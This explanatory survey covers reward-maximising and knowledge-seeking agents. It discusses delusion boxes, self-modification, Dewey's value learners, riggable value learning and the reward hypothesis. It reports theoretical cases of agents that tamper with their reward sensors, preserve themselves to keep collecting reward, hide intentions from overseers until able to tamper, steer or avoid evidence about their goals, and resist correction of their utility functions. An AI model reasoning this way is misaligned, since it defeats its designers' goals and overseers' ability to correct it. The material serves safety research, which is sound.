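This does blind the agent. The predictor, and in general the goal seeker, has to replace the whole percept, while the reward agent needs to change only one number, the reward.

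### Why the knowledge seeker leaves the box alone

The knowledge seeker gains nothing from percepts it can already predict. If the box outputs the results of a program the agent wrote, those results can't rule out any world that has a box. In the example above, $\rho(h)$ would therefore never fall below 1/1,024. Percepts from the inner environment could push it much lower, towards the $2^{-1000}$ weight of the true program. The agent wants $\rho(h)$ as low as possible, so it keeps looking at the inner environment.

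Ring and Orseau claim only that the optimal knowledge seeker won't use the box *consistently*. It could still experiment with the box to find out how it works. It could also run a program that loses no information, such as one that flips every bit.

Ring and Orseau present all of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs, and Hibbard notes that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. For the reward agent, the inequality is sound, but the agent still has to become confident enough that the box exists. The argument about the knowledge seeker concerns an agent that already knows its true environment. They expect the learning version to end up behaving the same way, but AIXI doesn't always learn to behave like AIμ, so this convergence needs its own proof.

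Hibbard also points out that the arguments apply to any agent that fits the template, whether or not it forms its beliefs with the universal prior.

### Agents whose code can change

So far, using the box has carried no risk because nothing could damage the agent. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the code. The agent's action now has a third part, a proposal for its own next code, and its percept includes the code that will actually run. The agent is mortal in the sense that it may stop pursuing its original utility if its code changes.

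For comparison, they define a *survival agent*. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Like the reward agent, it weights the next $m$ steps equally.

They then show that the optimal reward agent is equivalent to the optimal survival agent under two conditions:

- The code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0.
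- The observation can carry all the information from the inner environment, including the true reward, so the agent loses nothing by changing the reward it receives.

The reward agent's best plan is to keep the box set to 1. It then receives a reward of 1 at each step while its code is intact and 0 once the simpleton takes over, which are the same values as the survival agent's utilities. With 100 steps to go, the agent collects a total reward of 100 if its code is never overwritten and 40 if it is overwritten after 40 steps. What its designer wanted it to do matters to the agent only if it affects this total.

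The conditions are restrictive, and the result applies to an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think the result holds more generally for reward agents with access to a delusion box, but they don't prove this.

Hutter expected survival to restrain an agent from hacking its reward. The agent in Ring and Orseau's model does have a strong reason to survive, but only because a longer life gives it more steps at the maximum reward. It gets that reward by using the box, which poses no danger to its code.

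*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes wireheading experiments in which rats sometimes starved to death because they preferred electrical stimulation of their brains' reward centres to food. An optimal reward agent with a long horizon would instead make sure it was fed.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this reasoning to an agent that people would shut down if they caught it tampering. The agent would do better to hide its intentions until it was powerful enough to tamper without being shut down. The possibility of tampering later would give it a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now. Ring and Orseau's model has no such overseers, so their result supports the claim about self-preservation but not the one about deception.

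An agent that can rewrite its code could also change its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes the worry that such an agent would switch to a trivial goal and then strive only to survive. It also cites a 2008 counterargument by Stephen Omohundro that an agent will want its future self to keep the same goal, because that makes the goal more likely to be achieved. This argument does not rule out using the delusion box, because the reward agent can keep its goal and change its input instead.

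The goal seeker and the predictor face a harder choice than the reward agent, because using the box cuts them off from information they may need to survive. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal seeker might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. Or it might pursue the real goal, unless that was too dangerous. The predictor has to look at the world to avoid threats, but doing so causes prediction errors.

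Even the survival agent may know less than it should. Suppose action 0 deletes its code for one step and then restores it, while action 1 is harmless. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it will never try action 0 again, so it won't find out if action 0 later becomes safe or even useful.

The knowledge seeker also has to protect its code, because the simpleton would learn nothing, and this makes it more cautious. But staying intact isn't enough for high utility, because it still has to find something it doesn't know.

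### Knowledge as a utility function

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed this kind of agent as a model of intelligence in its own right. He wanted an agent that, unlike AIXI, needed no teacher. Its only goal is to explore its world completely. What counts as knowledge still depends on the agent's hypotheses and prior, but nobody has to supply it from outside.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a knowledge seeker never has to decide when to stop exploring, because exploring is its only goal. This helps it achieve strong asymptotic optimality, which AIXI can't. Orseau proved the knowledge seeker's optimality for a class of horizon functions in deterministic computable environments. The value that becomes optimal is the agent's own measure of knowledge, not reward.

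Later work uses two versions that score each percept separately:

$$u_{\text{Square}} = -\xi(x \mid ha) \qquad\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log_2 \xi(x \mid ha)$$

Here $\xi$ is the agent's weighted mixture of hypotheses. Both versions prefer percepts that the agent considered unlikely. A percept with probability 1/2 is worth −0.5 to the Square agent and 1 bit to the Shannon agent. At probability 1/1,024, the values are about −0.001 and 10 bits. The Square agent's utility cannot exceed 0, but the Shannon agent's has no upper limit.

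These agents work well only if the world is deterministic. An agent that can't predict the next percept in a deterministic world must be missing some knowledge, but in a random world it may know everything there is to know and still be unable to predict. A Square or Shannon agent could watch television static forever without learning anything, because the static would keep supplying unlikely percepts. Ring and Orseau's original version has the same problem because it treats a noisy world as a mixture of deterministic programs, so every random bit appears to rule out half of them. It would even have a reason to use a delusion box that could generate random numbers.

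Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this problem with an agent called KL-KSA. It values a percept by how much the percept reduces uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

$$u_{\text{KL}}(h_t) = \text{Ent}(w \mid h_{t-1}) - \text{Ent}(w \mid h_t)$$

$w$ represents the agent's beliefs about the hypotheses, and Ent is the entropy of those beliefs, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The coin-toss cases below show the difference. In each, the agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely on the next toss.

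| What the agent knows about the coin | Expected Shannon utility | Expected KL utility |
|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| It has two heads or two tails, with equal probability | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| It lands on one side 90% of the time, but either side is equally likely to be the favoured one | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

The Shannon agent values all three tosses equally. KL-KSA ignores the fair coin and prefers the coin whose next toss will settle the question.

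Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, whereas AIXI's guarantee covers only the path it follows. They also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. If Hutter's heaven and hell each return the same percept forever, heaven would be as worthless to KL-KSA as hell, because it could learn nothing more in either.

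Semimeasure loss causes another problem, even without noise in the percepts. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows that a knowledge seeker can choose an uninformative action if it doesn't rescale its probabilities to add up to 1. For example, suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses. After action A, the environment continues with probability 0.1, and the next percept reveals which hypothesis is true. After action B, it continues with probability 0.5, but the percept is the same under both hypotheses. Without rescaling, the Shannon agent's expected utility is about 0.43 bits for A and 0.5 bits for B, so it chooses the uninformative action, B.

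### What the AIXIjs experiments measured

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes AIXIjs as the first experimental comparison of AIXI's variants. Its agents use the same formulas as the ideal versions, but with a small set of hypotheses and a planner that samples possible futures instead of considering them all. The Square, Shannon and KL agents differ from the reward agent only in their utility functions.

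The main test environment is a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step, the agent perceives which of its four sides have walls and receives a reward. The reward is −1 for walking and −10 for hitting a wall. One tile, the dispenser, looks like any other empty tile but gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 0.75 at each step. The knowledge seekers receive the same rewards but treat them only as data.

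Aslanides measured the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps. He tested two sets of beliefs. In the first, the agent knows the maze and has to learn only where the dispenser is. In the second, it has separate beliefs about every tile, so it has much more to learn. The table shows averages and standard deviations over 50 runs.

| Agent | Only the dispenser's location is unknown | Separate beliefs about every tile |
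|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The KL agent explored most in both cases, but part of its lead in the first column was luck. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every action had zero value and it wandered at random, sometimes onto new tiles. The Square and Shannon agents stayed on the dispenser because its random rewards were the only noise in the maze. The second column is a better test of deliberate exploration, since the agent learns nothing about the other tiles by finding the dispenser. Aslanides attributes the Shannon agent's low score there to its unlimited utility, which the planner handles badly.

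In another experiment, Aslanides placed a source of random percepts next to the starting tile. The Square and Shannon agents stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, while the KL agent ignored it and explored normally. This matches the theory, although he designed the maze to produce this failure.

The KL agent explores better but needs more computation. A reward agent reads its utility directly from the percept, but the KL agent has to recalculate its uncertainty over all its hypotheses at every imagined step. The KL agent's planning time therefore grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, while the reward agent's grows linearly.

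In the maze where only the dispenser's location was unknown, the Square and Shannon agents collected more reward on average than the reward agent did, and this result remains unexplained. The maze favoured them because its only source of noise was also its only source of reward, but a reward agent with the same beliefs should still have done at least as well. Aslanides gave the reward agent's planner more than three times as many samples and got a similar result. He considered a bug in the planner but thought it unlikely.

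The knowledge seekers earned that reward by accident, and the cleaning robot could do its job by accident too. To a Shannon agent, cleaning produces an uncertain reading worth about 0.47 bits per step, while covering the sensor produces certain readings worth nothing. A Shannon robot would therefore clean the floor, but it would prefer to succeed only half the time, because each reading would then be worth a full bit. A KL robot that already knew all the probabilities would have no reason to prefer either plan, because it would learn nothing from them.

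Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of their four agents that behaves as designed when it has a delusion box. Hibbard objected that the knowledge seeker's utility function is very specialised. He wanted a way to prevent self-delusion in agents designed for many different purposes.

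## Utility over the whole interaction history: Dewey's and Heinisch's agents

Ring and Orseau's goal seeker needs no reward input because its designer writes the goal into its definition. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) generalized this idea in the same year. Dewey was looking for an alternative to reinforcement learning for agents far more intelligent than people. He proposed one agent with a fixed utility function over histories and another that learns which utility function to use.

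### Reward as the only goal

Suppose a hospital sends an agent a reward whenever a patient recovers. Dewey argues that the agent's only goal is reward. It cures patients only while that is the best way to get rewards. If the hospital rewarded it for clean floors instead, the agent would start cleaning without any change in its goal.

In *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), Anja Heinisch gives a similar example in which AIXI receives a reward whenever a human called Bob pushes a button. AIXI could earn the reward by helping Bob, but also by threatening him, as Hutter had warned, or by getting someone else to take his place.

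Dewey argues that reinforcement learning agents in the real world will often work at cross-purposes to people. In a simulated chess game, the designer can make winning the only possible source of reward, so maximising reward means trying to win. A real reward signal passes through buttons, wires and memory, and many things besides the intended one can trigger it.

The argument shows what the agent prefers, but not that tampering will be possible or worthwhile. The cleaning robot prefers reward over clean floors however long it has to live, but it still cleans if it has fewer than 10 steps to live. Dewey is concerned with agents that have repeatedly improved themselves, which would presumably have longer horizons and more ways to tamper.

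### The observation-utility maximiser

Dewey calls his first alternative an observation-utility maximiser. Its definition is easiest to understand next to a shortened version of AIXI's:

$$\text{AIXI:}\quad a_k=\arg\max_a\sum_{h_m}P(h_m\mid h_{k-1}a)\,[r_k+\ldots+r_m]$$

$$\text{Dewey:}\quad a_k=\arg\max_a\sum_{h_m}P(h_m\mid h_{k-1}a)\,U(h_m)$$

Here $P(h_m\mid h_{k-1}a)$ is the probability that the agent's complete history will be $h_m$ if it takes action $a$ now. The probability also depends on the agent's later choices, which AIXI's full formula handles with alternating sums and maxima.

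Only the last term changes. AIXI adds up numbers that the environment sends, while Dewey's agent applies a built-in function $U$ to the whole record of actions and percepts. The percept no longer needs to include a reward. If Bob's button still sends a number, the agent receives it as ordinary data, and $U$ determines whether it affects the utility.

This change guarantees very little by itself, because Dewey shows that every agent is an observation-utility maximiser for some $U$. For any agent, we can set $U$ to 1 for histories in which every action is the one that agent would have taken, and to 0 for all others. Maximising this $U$ reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly, even if the agent only destroys its own camera. So we can't predict how an observation-utility maximiser will behave without knowing its $U$.

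### The cleaning robot with a history utility

The cleaning robot's history contains its commands and its sensor readings. To test different utility functions, we give the robot a third plan, in which it spends the first step putting a photograph of a clean floor in front of the sensor. The photograph affects the readings and the room exactly as the cover does. The table shows the expected utility of each plan for a lifetime of 20 steps.

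| History utility | Clean | Cover | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Number of 1s, minus 20 if the robot ever covers the sensor | 18 | −1 | 19 |
| Number of 1s received while every command so far has been "clean" | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first function reads only the sensor, so the robot covers the sensor (or uses the photograph) just as AIXI does. The agent now does the calculation itself, but it gets the same numbers.

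The second function assigns very low utility to covering the sensor, so the robot uses the photograph instead. The designer could add a penalty for photographs, but would also have to anticipate mirrors, lamps and every other object that could fool the sensor. A robot that learns as well as AIXI might find one that the designer missed.

The third function lists what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. It works here because "clean" always has the same effect. A real robot's commands are closer to "move the left wheel", which can sweep the floor or push a box in front of the sensor, depending on where the box is. The history records the command and the reading, so $U$ would need to include a way of inferring from these what happened. This function also gives the robot no credit for useful actions that the designer didn't think of.

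### Can a reward learner behave the same way?

Some early readers doubted that Dewey had described a new kind of agent. Tim Tyler argued that a designer could get any finite sequence of actions from a reward learner by choosing its reward function and giving it false memories of earlier training. The memories would cover every situation up to some length and show which action had brought reward in each.

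Bill Hibbard made a similar point with a shorter construction. He set the reward to 0 at every step except the last, where it equals $U(h_m)$. The rewards then add up to $U(h_m)$, so the two agents choose the same actions. Dewey replied that a reward, by definition, comes from the environment. If the agent calculates the number itself, it is an observation-utility maximiser, even if the number is called a reward.

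The objection is correct about behaviour when the environment reliably sends rewards equal to the utilities. It fails when the agent can change its reward input, because the reward learner values the altered reward, while the utility agent still applies $U$ to the whole history.

### The value learner

Dewey's second proposal is for designers who can't write down the right $U$. A *value learner* considers a pool of candidate utility functions and weights each by how likely it is to be the right one, given the history:

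$$a_k=\arg\max_a\sum_{h_m}P(h_m\mid h_{k-1}a)\sum_U P(U\mid h_m)\,U(h_m)$$

The designer has to supply the candidate utility functions, the rule $P(U\mid h_m)$, and the agent's prior over environments. The rule specifies what counts as evidence about value. If the owner says "well done", the rule determines how much more or less probable each candidate becomes, and whether the remark counts for less when the owner hasn't seen the floor.

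The agent can correct its beliefs about the world by observing more of it, but it can't correct $P(U\mid h_m)$ this way, because that rule determines what every observation implies about value. A mistake in the rule would also affect how the agent interpreted any attempt to point out the mistake.

The weights depend on the complete future history, not just on what the agent has seen so far. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's agent, shows why this matters with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the right utility function depends on which. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking the customer's location lowers utility by 0.1. The drone's expected utility is 0.5 if it guesses and 0.9 if it checks first. But if it judged the second plan by its current, evenly split weights, it would value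 a delivery to either place at 0.5, so it would not check.

The same post points out that the value learner is formally an observation-utility maximiser. The inner sum, $\sum_U P(U\mid h_m)\,U(h_m)$, takes a history and returns a number, so it is a history utility. For the drone, this utility is 1 if the sandwich goes where the evidence in the history indicates the customer is. The value learner is useful because a designer may find it easier to say what would count as evidence for a goal than to specify the goal.

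### Steering the evidence

The value learner's evidence is part of its history, and its actions affect that history. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a magic button that rewrites human brains. If humans supply the evidence about value and pressing the button would raise the agent's expected utility, the design has a problem, even if the agent's job is only to pick out pictures of the digit 9.

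The agent might also avoid evidence it doesn't want. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and considers the two equally likely to be right. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers first, and their answer would settle the question.

If the agent has no idea what they will say, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Acting without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, because the agent would choose three deaths, which have a higher expected value than one cake. So it asks. But suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, for one cake, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent kills three people without asking.

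The fault is in the rule for updating values. The agent knows what the answer would be, but its weights stay at 50-50 until somebody gives it. An ordinary Bayesian who knew that tomorrow's evidence would support a belief would hold that belief today. Armstrong therefore requires that no action change the *expected* weight of any utility function, a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics".

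Even this condition doesn't stop the agent from avoiding information. Suppose it can make either three of whichever is easier, cake or death, or one of the harder, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it never learns which is right, it makes three of the easier one, for an expected utility of 1.5. If it learns that the right one is whichever is harder, it makes one of that, for a utility of 1. It would therefore rather not know, although the expected weights of cake and death are 50-50 either way. Armstrong's stronger condition rules this out by requiring the expected weights to stay the same conditional on any fact, such as "cake is easy". He says it isn't clear how to design such an agent, or whether the condition is too strong to be useful.

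Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed these ideas further in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, where they call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the expected result. In their example, a child will choose a career by asking one parent, and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor 1 under the doctor's, so the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother. In more elaborate cases, an agent with a riggable process may accept a loss under every candidate function to steer what it learns.

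An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent will play white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals without swapping the sides. Each goal has a probability of 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent's goal is for its opponent to win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

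To prevent this, Armstrong and colleagues define an *uninfluenceable* process, in which the environment alone determines which utility function is right, or how likely each one is to be right. In the notation used for Dewey's agent, this means

$$P(U\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(U\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The history matters only as evidence about the environment $\mu$. For example, if the child's parents always agree, asking either of them only shows the child which kind of world it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

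Dewey's formula allows a rule of this form but doesn't require it. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey recognised that the agent can't deliberately raise the probability of a chosen utility function if the rule is well behaved. Such a rule is hard to write because the designer has to specify $P(U\mid\mu)$ for every environment, including those in which the agent can bribe, confuse or replace the people it is supposed to learn from.

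### Heinisch's agent

Heinisch was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organisation, in 2012. Her agent keeps AIXI's universal prior and its alternating sums and maxima, but replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over complete histories. She considers this strictly safer than a reward system but strictly harder to specify, because the designer must know the function in advance.

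The second claim is too strong. A history utility can simply add up the rewards, as Heinisch herself notes, and then it is no safer than AIXI. A commenter on her post raised the more general problem that the agent has only its sensory data to distinguish real from apparent success. (Alex Mennen's reply, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, tries to let the agent value things it cannot observe.)

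Heinisch also considers how large utilities can be. AIXI's rewards have to be bounded because they are part of the percept, and there are only finitely many possible percepts. A utility over histories doesn't need a separate bound, because finitely many actions and percepts and a finite lifetime allow only finitely many histories, so the expected utility is always finite.

Expected utility can be undefined when there are infinitely many possible futures. De Blanc (2009) shows in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that, under certain assumptions, an unbounded utility function over infinite sequences of percepts leaves the expected utility of every computable policy undefined. This happens because utilities can grow at least as fast as the prior's weights shrink. Suppose that for every $n$, some program of $n$ bits leads to a utility of $2^n$. Its weight is $2^{-n}$, so each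 of these programs adds 1 to the total, and there are infinitely many of them.

Heinisch suggests using a number system with infinite and infinitesimal quantities, so that the agent could still compare such utilities. She would keep the set of actions finite, which guarantees that a best action exists. She also keeps the finite horizon, but calls it a very problematic assumption.

### When the utility function can change

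In AIXI's definition, nothing in the environment can alter the agent. A real machine would store its utility function in memory, where a programmer, an accident or the machine itself could rewrite it. Heinisch models this possibility with a screen that shows the agent's current utility function and may show a different one later. She defines three agents that respond to this possibility differently, and a commenter on *Universal agents and utility functions* added a fourth.

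To compare them, Heinisch uses the Simpleton Gambit, a choice from Orseau and Ring. The agent can get maximum utility at every future step if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same action.

| Agent | How it values the future | Does it accept the gambit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By its current function, assuming that it will keep it | It depends on whether the function mentions the change itself |
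| 2 | By whichever function it will have at each step | Yes, if the later gain exceeds the immediate loss |
| 3 | By the function it will have at the end | Always |
| 4 | By its current function, while expecting its later self to follow the new one | No, provided that the simpleton does worse by the current function |

For Agent 2, the gambit can give the same result as covering the sensor. If the agent gets the robot's 0.9 per step over a lifetime of 20 steps, and the change takes up the first step, its total is 19 if it accepts and 18 if it refuses, so it accepts. This happens even if its original utility function was about clean floors, not sensor readings.

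Agent 1 has a different problem. In another example from the comments, the agent chooses A or B twice, and its utility function changes between the two choices.

| Choices | Original function | New function |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 chooses A because it plans to choose A again and get 10. After its utility function changes, it chooses B instead, and the result is worth −1 by the original function. Heinisch calls this agent dynamically inconsistent because it prepares for opportunities that it predictably won't take. Agent 4 foresees the change and chooses B at the start. It chooses B again after the change, and the result is worth 1 by the original function, the best it can get.

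Agents can disagree with their later selves even if their utility function never changes. An agent that always looks 10 steps ahead counts utility over steps 1 to 10 at first, then over steps 2 to 11. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that such an agent would want to modify itself to look only 9 steps ahead next time, then 8, so that its later selves would still count only the steps up to step 10.

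Heinisch rejected Agents 1 and 3 and invited readers to find flaws in Agent 2. One reader replied that Agent 2 would try to acquire utility functions that are easy to satisfy. She agreed that it would probably accept the gambit in some cases, depending on how many steps were left and what it would have to give up to make the change.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* later defined three similar types of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by its modified utility function, much like Agent 2. The *ignorant* and *realistic* agents both use their current utility function, but only the realistic one accounts for how a modification would change its later behaviour. They correspond closely to Agents 1 and 4, respectively.

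Hibbard proved that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it evaluates changes by its current function and makes only those it expects to be strict improvements. The result doesn't depend on the choice of utility function, so it also applies to Dewey's agent. It doesn't cover accidents, changes made by other people or tampering with a sensor.

In a newsgroup thread that Tyler (2011) started about Dewey's paper, Curt Welch doubted that the distinction between these agents would hold in a real machine. He argued that any physical version of Dewey's agent must contain hardware that calculates the value and other hardware that picks actions to maximise the result. The first part then supplies reward to the second, he said, and a sufficiently intelligent agent will find that it can tamper with the first part. Tyler partly disagreed, replying that if the evaluator is inside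 the agent, the designer can build in the goal directly, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from a signal. But he accepted that this might make little difference to wireheading.

Welch's conclusion holds if the machine picks actions by predicting what its value hardware will output later, as Agent 2 does. A machine like Agent 4 would apply its current value calculation to imagined futures, including ones where it had tampered with that hardware, and would assign no extra value to the tampering. Both machines contain the hardware Welch describes. The definitions specify which calculation the agent performs, but not how to build a machine that reliably performs it.

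An agent that protects its utility function would also resist programmers who were trying to correct a mistake in it. Armstrong proposes making the agent indifferent to such corrections by compensating it for any change in expected utility. Suppose it expects a utility of 10 if it keeps its old function $u$, and 4 under the new function $v$ if it switches. After the switch, its utility becomes $v - 4 + 10$, so it expects 10 either way and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. The agent maximises $v$ after the switch but only $u$ before it, so until then it would sacrifice anything valuable under $v$ for a tiny gain in $u$. It also has no reason to protect the mechanism that lets its programmers make the correction.

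## The reward hypothesis: when a reward sum can express a goal

Tyler and Hibbard doubted that Dewey's agent was new, because a designer could get the same behaviour from a reward learner by choosing the right rewards. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, had made a broader claim in 2004 with his *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. If he is right, the reward input doesn't limit the goals a designer can give AIXI.

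Nobody can prove or refute the hypothesis without first defining "goal". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a preference between gambles, where a gamble is a probability distribution over finite histories. The goal doesn't depend on the environment, which only limits the available gambles. One policy is at least as good as another if, at every step from some point onward, the gamble it produces is at least as good as the other's.

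### Five axioms

Four of their five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

*Completeness* requires an agent to judge, for every pair of gambles, either that one is better or that they are equally good. Being indifferent between an apple and a banana is allowed, since that means judging them equally good, but someone who thinks that justice and mercy can't be compared breaks this axiom.

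*Transitivity* rules out cycles of preference. A robot violates it if it prefers a clean kitchen to a clean hall, a clean hall to a clean bathroom, and a clean bathroom to a clean kitchen. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because the kitchen's number would have to be higher than itself.

*Independence* means that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C, for any C and any weighting of the coin.

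*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A limit on expected damage breaks both independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with abstract payoffs, but it also works with a cleaning robot that has three plans:

| Plan | Steps with a clean floor | Vases broken |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 2 |
| Slow | 8 | 1 |
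| Idle | 0 | 0 |

The robot should keep the floor clean for as many steps as possible, but the expected number of broken vases must not exceed 1. Any plan within the limit is better than any plan over it, so Slow is better than Fast. If each is mixed half and half with Idle, the Slow mixture averages 4 clean steps and half a broken vase, while the Fast mixture averages 10 clean steps and one broken vase. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the Fast mixture is better, which violates independence.

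Continuity fails because Slow is better than Idle and Idle is better than Fast, but no gamble between Slow and Fast is exactly as good as Idle. Any chance of Fast raises the expected damage above 1 and makes the gamble worse than Idle. With no chance of Fast, the robot gets Slow, which is better than Idle.

The best the robot can do is toss a fair coin between Fast and Idle. No reward sum can make the coin toss strictly best, because its expected reward is the average of the rewards for Fast and Idle, and an average can't be higher than both.

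Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with such a goal can abandon its own plan after an event it knew might happen. Suppose the coin comes up Fast. The robot is now certain to break two vases if it carries on, so Fast exceeds the limit and Slow becomes the better plan. Bowling and colleagues find this reversal much harder to accept than a violation of independence in the abstract.

Their fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns time. Let $t\cdot A$ be the gamble A with one extra step $t$ at the beginning. If we write $u$ for how good a gamble is, the axiom says

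$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step $t$. Starting both gambles with the same step can shrink the difference between them or erase it, but can't reverse it. (The official version states this as indifference between two mixtures, so that it doesn't presuppose $u$.)

A preference for variety violates this axiom. Suppose a robot visits the kitchen and then the hall, and its goal is to sweep one and mop the other. In the hall, it prefers to mop if it swept the kitchen and to sweep if it mopped the kitchen, so its preference depends on what it did earlier.

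Caution can break it too. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between another 0 and another 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, with no variance. If the goal is the mean minus three times the variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1, so the agent's choice should depend on what it has already received. (As a preference over all gambles, a variance penalty also breaks independence, because variance isn't an average of scores given to separate outcomes.)

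### What the theorem delivers

The first four axioms hold exactly when some function $u$ assigns a number to every history so that the better gamble always has the higher expected $u$. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and $u$ is a history utility of the kind Dewey used.

With the fifth axiom, $u$ breaks up into rewards. Set B in the formula above to the empty history, which has a utility of 0, and call the utility of a single step its reward, $r(t)=u(t)$. For any history $h$, this gives

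$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Applying the formula again to the rest of the history gives a discounted sum of rewards, each of which depends on only one step. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that any reward and discount of this form produce preferences that satisfy all five axioms. So a one-step reward can express a goal, in their sense, if and only if the goal satisfies the axioms.

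The preferences also determine the discount $\gamma(t)$. If it is always 1, the agent maximises the plain sum of rewards. If it is a constant below 1, the agent discounts future rewards at a fixed rate. A $\gamma(t)$ of 0 marks the end of an episode, after which rewards no longer count.

The theorem doesn't establish whether people's goals satisfy the axioms. Psychologists have shown that human choices often violate them, but Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behavior is separate from the goals they are trying to express.

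### Tasks that no one-step reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had tested the hypothesis in a narrower setting. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards. The environment has finitely many states, Bob can see the current one, and each reward depends only on the latest state, action and next state. They consider three ways for Alice to define a task:

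- a set of acceptable policies, which must all earn more than every other policy;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

Each of these definitions allows tasks that no such reward can express. Their main example has the same structure as sweeping one room and mopping the other. Let the robot alternate between kitchen and hall forever, and write $V(\text{sweep},\text{mop})$ for the value of always sweeping the kitchen and mopping the hall. Since rewards depend only on the current room and action, each policy's value is a kitchen part plus a hall part. It follows that

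$$V(\text{sweep},\text{mop})+V(\text{mop},\text{sweep})=V(\text{sweep},\text{sweep})+V(\text{mop},\text{mop})$$

The two acceptable policies on the left can't both be worth more than each unacceptable policy on the right, because then the left side would be larger.

Whether a reward sum can express a goal also depends on how success is defined. Suppose every policy is acceptable except mopping both rooms. If the three acceptable policies must have equal value, then by the same equation, mopping both rooms must have that value too. If they only need a higher value than mopping both rooms, Alice can reward sweeping more than mopping.

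Another task that a reward can't express is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Any reward that makes "always north" and "always east" both optimal also makes it optimal to go north in some squares and east in others.

To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks aren't rare mathematically, but it doesn't show how often a designer would run into one, because a random set of policies isn't much like a task that someone would want done.

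Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but Alice has to know the environment to use it. A task can be expressible in each of two environments even if no single reward expresses it in both. This would be a serious problem for the designer of a universal agent, who can't know in advance which environment the agent will face. The problem doesn't arise for a preference over histories that satisfies Bowling and colleagues' axioms, because the resulting reward is correct in every environment.

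Bowling and colleagues trace the kitchen-and-hall example to their fifth axiom. In another of the 2021 counterexamples, however, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in what it does in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce identical histories, so no goal, as Bowling and colleagues define it, can favour one over the other.

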